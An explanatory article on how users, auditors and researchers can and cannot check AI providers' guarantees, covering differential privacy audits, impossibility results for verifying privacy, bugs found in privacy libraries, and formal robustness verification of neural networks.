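# Why users find it hard to check whether AI systems keep their guarantees

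## What a guarantee is and what checking one requires

A guarantee about an AI system is a provider's claim that the system has a certain property, for example that it protects privacy, translates accurately, or was never trained on a certain body of text. The provider is the organisation that trains, sells or runs the system. The user is a person or organisation that relies on the system without having built it, such as a patient, a hospital or a law firm. Some guarantees rest on a mathematical proof, some on measurements, and some only on the provider's word.

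Users of most technologies take a lot on trust. Airline passengers, for example, rely on aviation's laws, technical standards and institutions instead of inspecting the aircraft themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) starts from the observation that AI has few such safeguards. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways of telling whether the organisations kept to them. One question in the report is whether a user can verify the privacy claims made for a new AI system that translates sensitive documents. OpenAI, which helped write the report, added in a summary that this uncertainty could tempt competing companies to cut corners.

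### Four promises about one translator

Suppose a law firm wants to send confidential contracts to an AI translation service, and the provider makes four promises. The system reveals no more than a stated amount about any one person whose data was used to train it. It translates 97 percent of sentences in legal documents correctly. The provider does not train its models on customers' text. The translator does not behave harmfully.

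Verifying a promise means establishing that it is true, and refuting it means establishing that it is false. A firm that looks for evidence against a promise and finds none has neither verified nor refuted it.

The accuracy figure is the easiest to check. The firm can draw 200 sentences at random from its own contracts and pay professional translators to mark the system's translations. If the figure holds for these contracts, about six sentences should be wrong. The odds of finding twenty wrong would then be less than one in 100,000, so the firm could reject the figure if it found that many. Six wrong sentences would support the figure only loosely, because that result is consistent with a true error rate of about 1 to 6 percent. The result would also apply only to contracts like these and to the version of the system that the firm tested.

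To test the promise about customers' text, the firm could invent a clause naming a nonexistent company and put it in a document. If a later model completes the clause from its opening words, that is evidence that the provider broke its promise. If the model doesn't, the firm has learned very little, because a model can train on a text and never repeat it. Verifying the promise would require a full record of the data used to train every one of the provider's models, and some reason to believe the record is complete.

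The privacy promise draws on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a system's outputs. An attack that detects people's presence in the training data more reliably than the limit allows would refute the promise. Verifying it requires a proof that the training procedure stays within the limit, and evidence that the provider's code follows that procedure and that the provider ran that code. The law firm has neither the proof nor the evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that non-experts may have a different idea of privacy in mind, so the firm may also misread the promise. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about whether a given person was in the dataset, but people can still draw conclusions about that person from patterns in other people's data.

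The last promise is that the system will not behave harmfully. One bad output is enough to refute it, such as a translation that drops the "not" from "shall not be liable", provided that both sides agree to count this as harm. Verifying the promise would require covering every document that anyone might submit, including documents an attacker wrote to trigger a harmful output. This is an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property, and such claims raise further difficulties when the systems are very capable. The word "harmful" is also a problem, because a proof can cover only what someone has defined. Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI* that researchers have not yet formalised some of the properties people want from AI systems, including ethical conduct, and may never do so.

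A single counterexample disproves a claim about all inputs, but no finite number of good outputs can prove it. This difference is smaller for claims about rates, such as accuracy, because samples can then count as evidence for or against the claim. When a claim is so vague that nothing could count against it, such as "we take your privacy seriously", it can't be tested at all. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely to be true. This is a looser standard than proof, but it may be the best available for many claims about AI.

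### Who checks, and with what access

A checker's options depend on what the provider lets them see. Access is usually described as ranging from black-box to white-box, and documents about the system are a separate category.

| Access | What the checker has | What it allows with the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Score translations, plant invented clauses, hunt for harmful outputs |
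| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Notice that the model finds a planted clause suspiciously likely, even if it never prints the clause |
| White-box | All the parameters (the numbers that training sets), the architecture, and the internal activations (the values the network computes on the way to an output) | Search methodically for inputs that cause failures, or attempt a proof |
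| Documents | Training logs, lists of data sources, design records, internal test results | Trace what the provider did with customers' text, and how it arrived at 97 percent |

An ordinary customer has black-box access. Even white-box access would not answer every question, because a model's parameters do not include a list of the texts used to train it. An expert who had all of the translator's parameters might still be unable to tell whether the firm's contracts were used to train it. A data inventory could answer that quickly, but the customer would have to trust the provider, who wrote it.

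This is the case for an auditor, an independent outsider who examines the system with access that users lack. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* accepts that developers have good reasons to withhold some things, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but warns that developers can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. It proposes giving auditors secure access to the private material. The auditors would need enough information about the system, a reputation to lose and someone to pay them. Companies may not grant such access in practice.

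Even generous access may not be enough to verify a claim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access and verification as different capacities, and lists verifying training data and model properties among the unsolved problems. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission examined what an injured person's expert would have to do to prove a fault or defect in cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. Even when they assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over documentation, training data and logs, the expert faced serious technical difficulties. They concluded that the law should ease victims' burden of proof.

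### Why reading the program does not settle the matter

An expert who has an ordinary program can sometimes settle a question by reading it, because a programmer wrote down the steps it follows. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that the program meets a requirement. Wing gives the standard notation, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M satisfies the property P. If M is a program whose parts take turns using shared data, P might be the property that the parts never all freeze while waiting for one another. A successful proof shows that P holds for every possible run, and a failed attempt may turn up a counterexample that shows the engineers what to repair. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon have used such methods.

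Machine learning changes what someone checking a system has to read. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the developer collects data that represent the problem and fits a mathematical model with many parameters to them. A machine translator's code, in the narrow sense, may be quite readable, because it tells the computer how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. But whether the translation keeps the "not" in "shall not be liable" depends on those numbers. In Wing's rough comparison, a deep neural network is like a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write.

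Often there is also no exact specification to check the behaviour against. A program that sorts a list has one: the output must contain the same items, in order. But nobody has written down a rule that defines the correct translations of every possible contract, and if somebody had, the provider would hardly need to train a system on examples. The right requirement can depend on the job, too. Wing's example is a system that recognises cars, which should ignore a dented door when used on the road but not when used on a factory's inspection line.

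Wing proposes adding the data to the formula, so that it becomes D, M ⊨ P, meaning that M satisfies P given assumptions D about the data the model will meet. This describes more accurately what a proof would show, but part of the difficulty now lies in justifying D. A model is useful because it handles data that nobody has seen yet, and anyone who describes those data in advance has to make assumptions about them, quite possibly the same ones used to build the model. Wing recognises this circularity and suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. For the law firm, D would have to describe all the contracts it will ever send. Wrong assumptions about data are a real risk in other fields too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite computer vision systems that fail to recognise objects under new lighting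 or against new backgrounds.

### Testing on samples and proof over all inputs

Developers mostly test their systems rather than verify them. The machine learning researchers Goodfellow and Papernot explain the difference in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects, while verification means making a convincing case that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of circumstances. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A tester who finds n inputs that cause failures knows that at least n such inputs exist, but a guarantee of security requires showing that at most n exist.

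Random sampling can give a probabilistic upper limit on the failure rate. If the translator fails on a fraction p of the firm's documents, the chance that n randomly chosen documents show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 documents without a failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A firm that sends 100,000 documents a year could still see about 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that future documents resemble the sample.

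An attacker breaks that assumption on purpose. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an image classifier that withstands one quick method of making misleading inputs but fails against slower, more thorough methods. The quick method's result was valid for the inputs tested, but the attacker chose others. A proof can rule out failures across a whole region of inputs at once. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks, but only for small changes around particular inputs, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that would need one.

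### Burrell's three kinds of opacity and Kroll's reply

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Opacity is intentional when someone deliberately hides a system's workings from the people it affects, and illiterate when only people with technical training could understand those workings. Intrinsic opacity comes from a basic mismatch between how algorithms process the world and how humans make sense of it.

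These obstacles call for different remedies. If the translator's provider keeps its training records secret, a court or regulator could order the provider to disclose them. If the firm's lawyers cannot understand the records, they can hire someone who can. Neither step helps when an expert with full access still cannot explain why the model dropped a "not".

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the usual justifications for secrecy (trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system) can also mask self-serving behaviour. They propose that strong disparities between social groups, or lopsided patterns of error, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the operator could then try to rebut. The disclosure could be partial or staged.

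In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that some systems are inscrutable by nature. He calls it a category error to look for understanding in the machinery and overlook the people who built it and chose to use it. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose, so an outsider can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the working system meets the requirements. None of these questions requires reading the parameters. For the same reason, Kroll holds that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. He doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, because aircraft systems are also complex and come with robust safety guarantees.

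Kroll's aircraft comparison seems too weak for his argument. By his own account, engineers in safety-critical fields start with properties that must always hold and design the system around them. A provider that trains a translator on a large body of text and measures it afterwards has worked in the opposite order. Kroll answers that fielding inadequate technology is malpractice. That may be the right judgment of the provider, but the law firm still cannot tell from it whether its contract was translated correctly.

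He also concedes that design records, though they nearly always exist, generally do not reach the people who need them for review, so he wants outsiders to study inputs, outputs and outcomes as well. His example is the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. *Transparency as design publicity* similarly proposes judging an inscrutable algorithm by its design goals and its performance against them. But people measure performance on samples, so the limits of testing apply here too. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* expresses more doubt about doing without explanations. It argues that lay people who cannot understand a system cannot meaningfully contest its decisions, and that expert users will fail to catch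 models that perform badly.

Kroll's approach works better for some promises than for others. A promise not to train on customers' text is about what people at a company do, so their procedures and records are directly relevant to checking it. For a promise to prevent harmful behaviour, the same records can show that the provider was careful, but a careful provider can still release a translation system that drops a "not".

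## A privacy guarantee stated as a mathematical bound

A provider that promises differential privacy commits to two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), with smaller numbers meaning stronger privacy. The promise is precise enough for an outsider with the right access to refute it by experiment, and researchers have done so. Verifying it is much harder, and sometimes impossible from outside.

### What ε and δ promise

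Training a model involves chance. Two runs on the same data produce two different models, so there is a certain probability that training will produce a model of a given kind. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

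For ε = 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23. If a model trained without a certain woman's record has a 10 percent chance of showing some feature, such as a tendency to complete her name, adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 12.3 percent plus δ. The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her record can't lower the chance much below 8.1 percent. The factor grows quickly with ε, from 2.7 at ε = 1 to 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

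The δ term allows for rare failures. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, describe a program that nearly always prints 0 but, with probability δ, prints something that identifies the whole database. This program satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so the guarantee means little unless δ is tiny. They suggest thinking of δ as about 10⁻⁸ and ε as about 0.1.

What the numbers mean also depends on which datasets count as differing in one record, and on what counts as a record. Some providers compare datasets with and without a record, while others compare datasets in which one record replaces another. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, point out that the same numbers typically give a guarantee twice as strong under replacement, because one replacement amounts to a removal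 and an addition. If each contract counts as a record and a client appears in ten contracts, the limit for that client is ten times ε. At ε = 0.21, this gives a factor of about 8 instead of 1.23.

### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the computer works out a gradient for each example, which is a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on that example. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and a noticeable effect on the model. At each training step, the standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), first clips the gradients, shrinking any longer than a fixed length C down to C. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.

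No single example can now move the sum by more than C. This maximum effect is called the sensitivity of the step, and noise that is large enough relative to it hides whether any one example was present. Each step still leaks a little information, so software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy losses over the whole training run and reports a final ε and δ.

The proof holds only if the noise matches the true sensitivity. If a programmer underestimates the sensitivity, the program adds too little noise but still runs normally, and the model is likely to be more accurate because noise harms accuracy. A user who judged the model by its performance would have no reason to suspect a problem.

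### How a membership test can refute the bound

A membership test is a way to guess whether a record was in a model's training data. A simple version uses the model's loss, which measures how far its prediction for that record is from the right answer. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the tester chooses a threshold and guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below it.

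To audit a training procedure, the tester trains many models with the record and many without it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without it that the test flags. If S in the definition is the set of models that the test flags, the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

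This has to hold for every possible test and every possible record, so a single test that does better refutes the claim.

Suppose a provider claims ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A tester trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, and the test flags 150 of the first group and 20 of the second. The FPR is 2 percent, so the claim allows a TPR of at most 2.718 × 2 percent, or about 5.4 percent, but the tester measured 15 percent. Some of the gap could be luck. With 95 percent confidence, though, the true FPR is below about 3.1 percent and the true TPR is above about 12.8 percent. Even these values require an ε of at least ln(12.8/3.1), or about 1.4, so the claim is false.

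A mathematical proof of privacy sets an upper limit on ε, and an audit sets a lower limit. If the audit's lower limit is above the proof's upper limit, the proof or the program contains a mistake.

### The audit of backpropagation clipping

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues found such a mistake in a real system in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). Timothy Stevens and colleagues had recently proposed backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips at two points in each layer of the network instead of clipping the finished gradient. It limits the layer's input to a length C₁ and the error signal coming back through it to a length C₂, so no example's gradient for that layer can be longer than C₁ × C₂. They reported 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This beat the previous best result by a factor of 30.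 They also published their code.

The auditors needed a record that would detectably affect the model. They took a digit from MNIST's separate test images, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. To choose the digit, they tried the first 25 test images, training 1,000 models with each one and 1,000 models with none. They trained another 2,000 models to find the best threshold for the loss, which was 2.64. They discarded these models so that a lucky choice of image or threshold could not affect the final result.

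For the audit itself, the researchers trained 100,000 models on the original images and 100,000 on the same images plus the altered digit. The test wrongly flagged 174 models in the first group and correctly flagged 4,922 in the second. With 174 false positives, the claimed bound would allow only about 216 true positives. After allowing generously for chance, the researchers concluded that ε was above 2.79, which corresponds to a factor of about 16 instead of the claimed 1.23. They were 99.9999999 percent confident that the implementation broke its guarantee.

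They estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor. They trained the rest to show that the true ε was more than ten times the claimed value, and to get a nicer-looking graph.

The test was a weak attack. It missed the altered digit in about 95 percent of the models trained on that digit, and it did not recover anyone's data. But the guarantee applies to weak attacks as well as strong ones, and this one succeeded far more often than the guarantee allowed.

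The mistake arose because the program averaged the loss over each batch of 4,096 images, which divided every error signal by 4,096 before clipping. Clipping then limited the divided signal to C₂, so one image could still change the batch's gradient by as much as C₁ × C₂. The code set the sensitivity to C₁ × C₂ divided by 4,096, as if the clipping had come first, and the noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. The inventors accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, but the model performs significantly worse with the correct amount. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other privacy programs with very similar errors.

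The audit depended on the published code. The test used only the finished models, but to produce those models the auditors had to run the training procedure more than 250,000 times on data they had chosen, with the original paper's settings. The code also let them find the cause, and they say their analysis would have been significantly more complicated without it. The law firm from the previous section can send sentences to its translator, but it cannot retrain the translator with and without a particular contract.

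If the altered digit had gone undetected, the guarantee would still have been unverified, because it covers every possible record and the auditors tested one. Tramèr and colleagues say this explicitly. But Annamalai and colleagues write that an audit that finds no violation can assure programmers and clients, at some level of confidence, that the implementation keeps its guarantee. This seems too strong, because the confidence level accounts only for chance in the tests the auditor ran, not for attacks and records that nobody tried.

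### Auditing larger models

An auditor can train thousands of digit recognisers because each one trains in half a minute. Few auditors could afford to train a large language model even twice, so researchers have looked for audits that need only one training run.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a method that Thomas Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023. The auditor invents many test records and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After a single training run, the auditor uses the model to guess how each coin landed. At ε = 0.21, and ignoring δ, the auditor can expect to guess correctly at most about 55 percent of the time. If the guesses are right much more often, the claim is false. But the method often finds a lower limit well below the true ε, even for a program that only adds normally distributed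 noise to a number. Xiang and colleagues obtained accurate limits in that simple case and worked out when one run can and cannot be enough.

Another way to save effort is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new result makes a false alarm more likely. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, simulated an analyst who did this with a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. After 200 data points, the rate had reached about 24 percent. Their method corrects for the repeated testing and determines the number of samples during the audit. They say that audits often use a hundred to a thousand times more samples than necessary.

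Annamalai and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on such audits, selected in January 2025. They looked for audits that needed only one or two runs, left the program unmodified, and produced an estimate close to the true ε. They found audits with all three properties only for simple programs, such as one that adds noise to a single statistic, and none for DP-SGD. If an audit's estimate is loose, a program that leaks twice as much as its provider claims might still pass.

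The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees the model after every training step, although most providers release only the final version. If an audit of the final model finds an ε far below the claimed one, auditors cannot tell from that result alone whether the attack was weak or the final model leaks less than the proof allows.

### Why a strong guarantee is hard to verify from outside

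Better attacks would not solve the whole problem. Gilbert and McMillan asked how many times an outsider would have to run a program to verify its privacy guarantee. They assumed the outsider could run the program on any database and collect as many outputs as needed, which is more access than most users have. They wanted a checking procedure that accepts a program at least two times in three if it keeps the guarantee, and rejects it at least two times in three if it misses the guarantee by more than a margin α.

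They proved that any such procedure can be turned into an attack. If the procedure needs r outputs from each database, then for any program that misses the guarantee by more than α, there are two databases differing in one record that an attacker can tell apart using only r outputs.

The proof considers a program that misses the guarantee and the pair of databases, D and D′, for which its privacy is worst. An attacker receives r outputs and tries to tell whether they came from D or D′. The attacker knows how the program works, so they generate another r outputs from D and run the checking procedure on the two batches. If the received outputs also came from D, both batches follow the same distribution, as they would under perfect privacy, and the procedure will probably accept. If they came from D′, it will probably reject. The attacker can therefore use the result to infer which database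 it was.

A program that only just misses a strong guarantee still hides individuals well, so an attacker needs a huge number of outputs to break its privacy. By the theorem, the checking procedure needs at least as many. If a customer could check a guarantee with a few outputs, an attacker could use the same few outputs to break the privacy of any program that missed it by more than α. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that "verifiability and privacy are directly at odds".

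An outsider who doesn't know how the program works needs a number of outputs that grows at least as fast as 1/α², and α has to be about as small as δ for the check to be useful. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this is roughly ten billion outputs from each database. For backpropagation clipping, each output is a trained model. One graphics processor trains two models a minute, so it would take about 9,500 years to train ten billion.

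When δ is zero, no finite number of outputs is enough to confirm the guarantee. A program might print a patient's name once in a trillion runs if she is in the database, and never if she isn't. This breaks the guarantee for every value of ε, but a checker who runs the program a million times will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

An outsider can still refute a claim when the violation is large, as it was with backpropagation clipping. A provider can also make verification easier by publishing the probability of each possible output. The outsider can check these probabilities against the program's outputs, which takes fewer runs than estimating them from scratch. Gilbert and McMillan found that even this check takes too many runs for the values of ε and δ that experts usually recommend. They argue that either the customer must accept a weaker guarantee or the provider must give more information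 or access.

### Checking with the program in hand

An outsider who has the source code could in principle calculate the probabilities instead of estimating them from outputs. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2020), in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private*, studied how hard this calculation is. For programs in general the problem is undecidable, meaning no method can give the right answer for every program, so they looked at a much simpler class, programs without loops that combine yes-or-no inputs with random coin flips.

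Even for these programs, deciding whether a given ε holds is extremely hard. The problem's exact complexity class is coNP^#P, which combines a search with a counting problem. To refute the claim, a checker has to find two inputs that differ in one record, and an output whose probabilities under those inputs differ by more than ε allows. Comparing the two probabilities means counting the sequences of coin flips that lead to that output, and 100 flips can land in about 10³⁰ ways. To verify the claim, the checker has to show that no such inputs and output exist. Even an approximate value of ε or δ can't be computed efficiently for all such programs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

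These results apply to a method that must work for every program, but many individual programs are easier to check. A programmer can write in a special language that tracks sensitivity, or build the program from the tested parts of libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics. But a company may then have to rewrite much of its existing software. Annamalai and colleagues add that the special languages assume the basic noise functions are correct and do not easily handle algorithms as complicated as DP-SGD.

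### The 2026 audit of privacy libraries

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to look for mistakes in code that takes less computation. The method runs a program twice, on two datasets that differ in one record. During the first run, it records the output of every function that adds noise. During the second, it substitutes the recorded outputs and uses the same random numbers everywhere else. The rest of the program should behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. The method also compares the inputs to each noise function across the two runs. If they differ by more than the stated sensitivity, the noise is too small.

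Their demonstration program counts the records in a dataset, doubles the count and adds noise, with a stated sensitivity of 1. For datasets of three and four records, the doubled counts are 6 and 8, which differ by 2, so the stated sensitivity is wrong. The method needs only two runs to find this error, while a membership test would need many. After their audit, Tramèr and colleagues had recommended a similar check, which the faulty code fails. It compares the size of a batch's gradient with the largest size that the stated sensitivity allows.

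Cebere and colleagues applied the method to 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. Their summary table lists 12 problems, one of which is an accountant that overstated the privacy loss, a mistake that costs accuracy but leaks nothing. The others include:

- In SmartNoise SDK, a function limited extreme values in the data and then did its calculation on the original data, so one outlier could have an unlimited effect.
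- In Synthcity, one choice of settings reduced the noise to zero.
- The MOSTLY AI engine sometimes spent its privacy budget twice on the same column and reported it once, so the true ε was double the reported one.
- In Private-PGM, the code for one algorithm understated a sensitivity that the original research code had set correctly. The error apparently came in when someone moved the algorithm to the new library.
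- Opacus, a library for private training, used the exact size of the dataset in its calculations although its guarantee treats the size as private. This matters mainly for small datasets. A similar report had been open for more than two years.

Cebere and colleagues audited parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP, JAX Privacy and Google's differential privacy library and found no violations there. They stopped work on each implementation once they found a bug, so their list of errors is probably incomplete.

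This grey-box access is demanding because the auditor needs to see how the program's parts connect, mark each noise function, and control the program's random numbers. Someone also has to mark by hand the values that should not depend on private data. The basic method assumes that the noise functions are correct, although an extended version tests them separately by running each one many times. The method does not yet work on programs spread over many computers, and it can miss errors that appear only with data the auditor did not try.

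### What the user of a finished product can check

The people who found these errors could all run the code, which users of commercial products usually can't do. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that when companies build differential privacy into their products, users have no way to test the real value of ε and have to trust the company.

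Local differential privacy adds the noise on the user's own device, before any data reaches the company, so users might seem better placed to check the guarantee. In its simplest form, a phone reporting a yes-or-no answer reverses it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or about 27 percent for ε = 1. The company cannot be sure of any one person's answer, but it can still estimate how many people in a large group would answer yes.

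Apple uses a local system to learn about its users' preferences. When Gilbert and McMillan wrote in 2018, Apple had published a white paper and a patent on the system, but many questions remained about how Apple had implemented it. Google had released a full description of RAPPOR, its system for collecting data privately. Users can learn from such a description what a company intends, but not whether the software on their phones follows it.

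A user also needs to know how often the device reports, because privacy losses add up, as they did in the MOSTLY AI engine. If a phone sends ten reports about the same habit, each with ε = 1, adding the losses gives a limit of ε = 10 for all ten together, a factor of about 22,000. A small ε for each report can therefore still mean weak protection over a month.

Gorla and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the noise, users cannot reliably estimate ε from outputs, however many they collect, because any method will be badly wrong for some pattern of noise. Estimation becomes possible if the probabilities change smoothly from one output to the next, as they do with the most common kinds of noise. But users may have to trust the company about this too. An estimate that contradicts the company's figure shows that the company was wrong about ε or about the smoothness, but a matching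 estimate could mean either that the claim is true or that the noise misled the method. Gorla and colleagues also offer a test for smoothness that catches some false claims but works poorly when the noise is only slightly less smooth than the company says.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of private training

Cryptography could let a provider show more without opening its code or data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider could use one to prove that it trained a model with a particular private algorithm, while keeping the training data and the model secret. This would give the law firm evidence about the training run that produced its own translator, which no audit of published code can provide.

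According to Cebere and colleagues, these proofs show that the program the provider ran matches the algorithm it meant to run, but not that the algorithm delivers the claimed ε and δ. What a proof guarantees therefore depends on what the provider has to prove. For example, the faulty program for backpropagation clipping could have produced a valid proof that the provider ran the published code, even though the noise was 4,096 times too small. It could not have produced a valid proof that the provider added the amount of noise the theory required.

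## A proof that a neural network is robust

A robustness proof aims to show that small changes to an input will not change a neural network's answer. Attackers can often change a classifier's answer with alterations too faint for a person to notice, and a successful proof would rule these out. Unlike the proof behind a differential privacy guarantee, which is about how a provider trains a model, a robustness proof is about the finished network, so anyone who has the parameters can attempt one without retraining.

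### The property

A classifier turns an input, which is a list of numbers, into one score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Take a particular input x* and a distance ε. The network is robust at x* if every input within ε of x* gets the same label as x*. If distance means the largest change to any single number, the condition is

label(x) = label(x*) for every x such that |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

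The margin is the current label's score minus a rival label's score. The network is robust at x* if the margin over every rival stays above zero throughout the region.

Testing can't check every image in such a region. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one, there are about 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

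### Bounds for a network with two neurons

The simplest method replaces each number with a range. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which is the margin between the current label and its only rival:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.65

The hidden neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. At x* = (0.6, 0.5), h₁ is 1.1, h₂ is 0.1 and the margin is 0.35. The method computes, one layer at a time, the lowest and highest values that each quantity could take for the inputs around x*.

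| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| margin | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.65 |

The margin's lower bound combines the lowest value of h₁ with the highest value of h₂. For ε = 0.05 this bound is above zero, so the network is robust, but for ε = 0.1 it is below zero and the method can't determine whether the network is robust.

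In fact, the network is robust for ε = 0.1 too. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.5 and the highest h₂ requires it to be 0.7, which can't both happen. The true lowest margin is 0.15. The method gives a looser bound because it calculates the ranges of h₁ and h₂ separately, although they share inputs. In a deep network, each layer combines ranges that are already too wide, so the final range may be too wide to prove robustness.

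More advanced methods carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that shared terms can cancel. Many also split the region and check each part separately, a strategy called branch and bound. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the lowest possible margin is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.65 = 0.05. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.7, it is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.65 = 0.05. Both are above zero, which proves that the network is robust for ε = 0.1.

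### Why exact checking is hard

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The range method is sound, but it is not complete because it failed to prove a true property.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because a ReLU neuron may be on for some inputs in a region and off for others, and each such neuron can double the number of cases. Szász and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that exact checking is NP-complete. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to confirm, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

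Edoardo Manino's test set for the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) shows where the difficulty comes from. Manino rewrote logic puzzles known as 3-SAT as neural networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each puzzle is a set of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution has to satisfy all of them. Each network input stands for one variable. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition, and another rises above zero if any input is not 0 or 1. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

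A fast, exact verifier for all networks could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. But as with the privacy programs, particular cases can be much easier. Four of the verifiers in the 2026 competition settled all 100 of Manino's puzzles, including the half that have no solution.

### The 2026 competition

Teams entered 13 verifiers, and the organisers ran them on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit, often under two minutes. A verifier solved an instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Many of the networks classify images. Others steer simulated vehicles, detect malware, or estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The smallest has about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million.

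The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or about 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, solved 46 percent. The winner's results varied a lot between test sets:

| Test set | Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
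| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 | Photograph classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Road sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

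The overall share depends heavily on which instances people proposed. Nearly a third came from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without those instances the winner's share falls from 94 to 91 percent. The CIFAR-100 and ViT sets lower the share, because their proposers had removed instances that a simple method could prove. So the 94 percent is useful for comparing verifiers, but users can't infer from it how likely a proof is to succeed on their own network.

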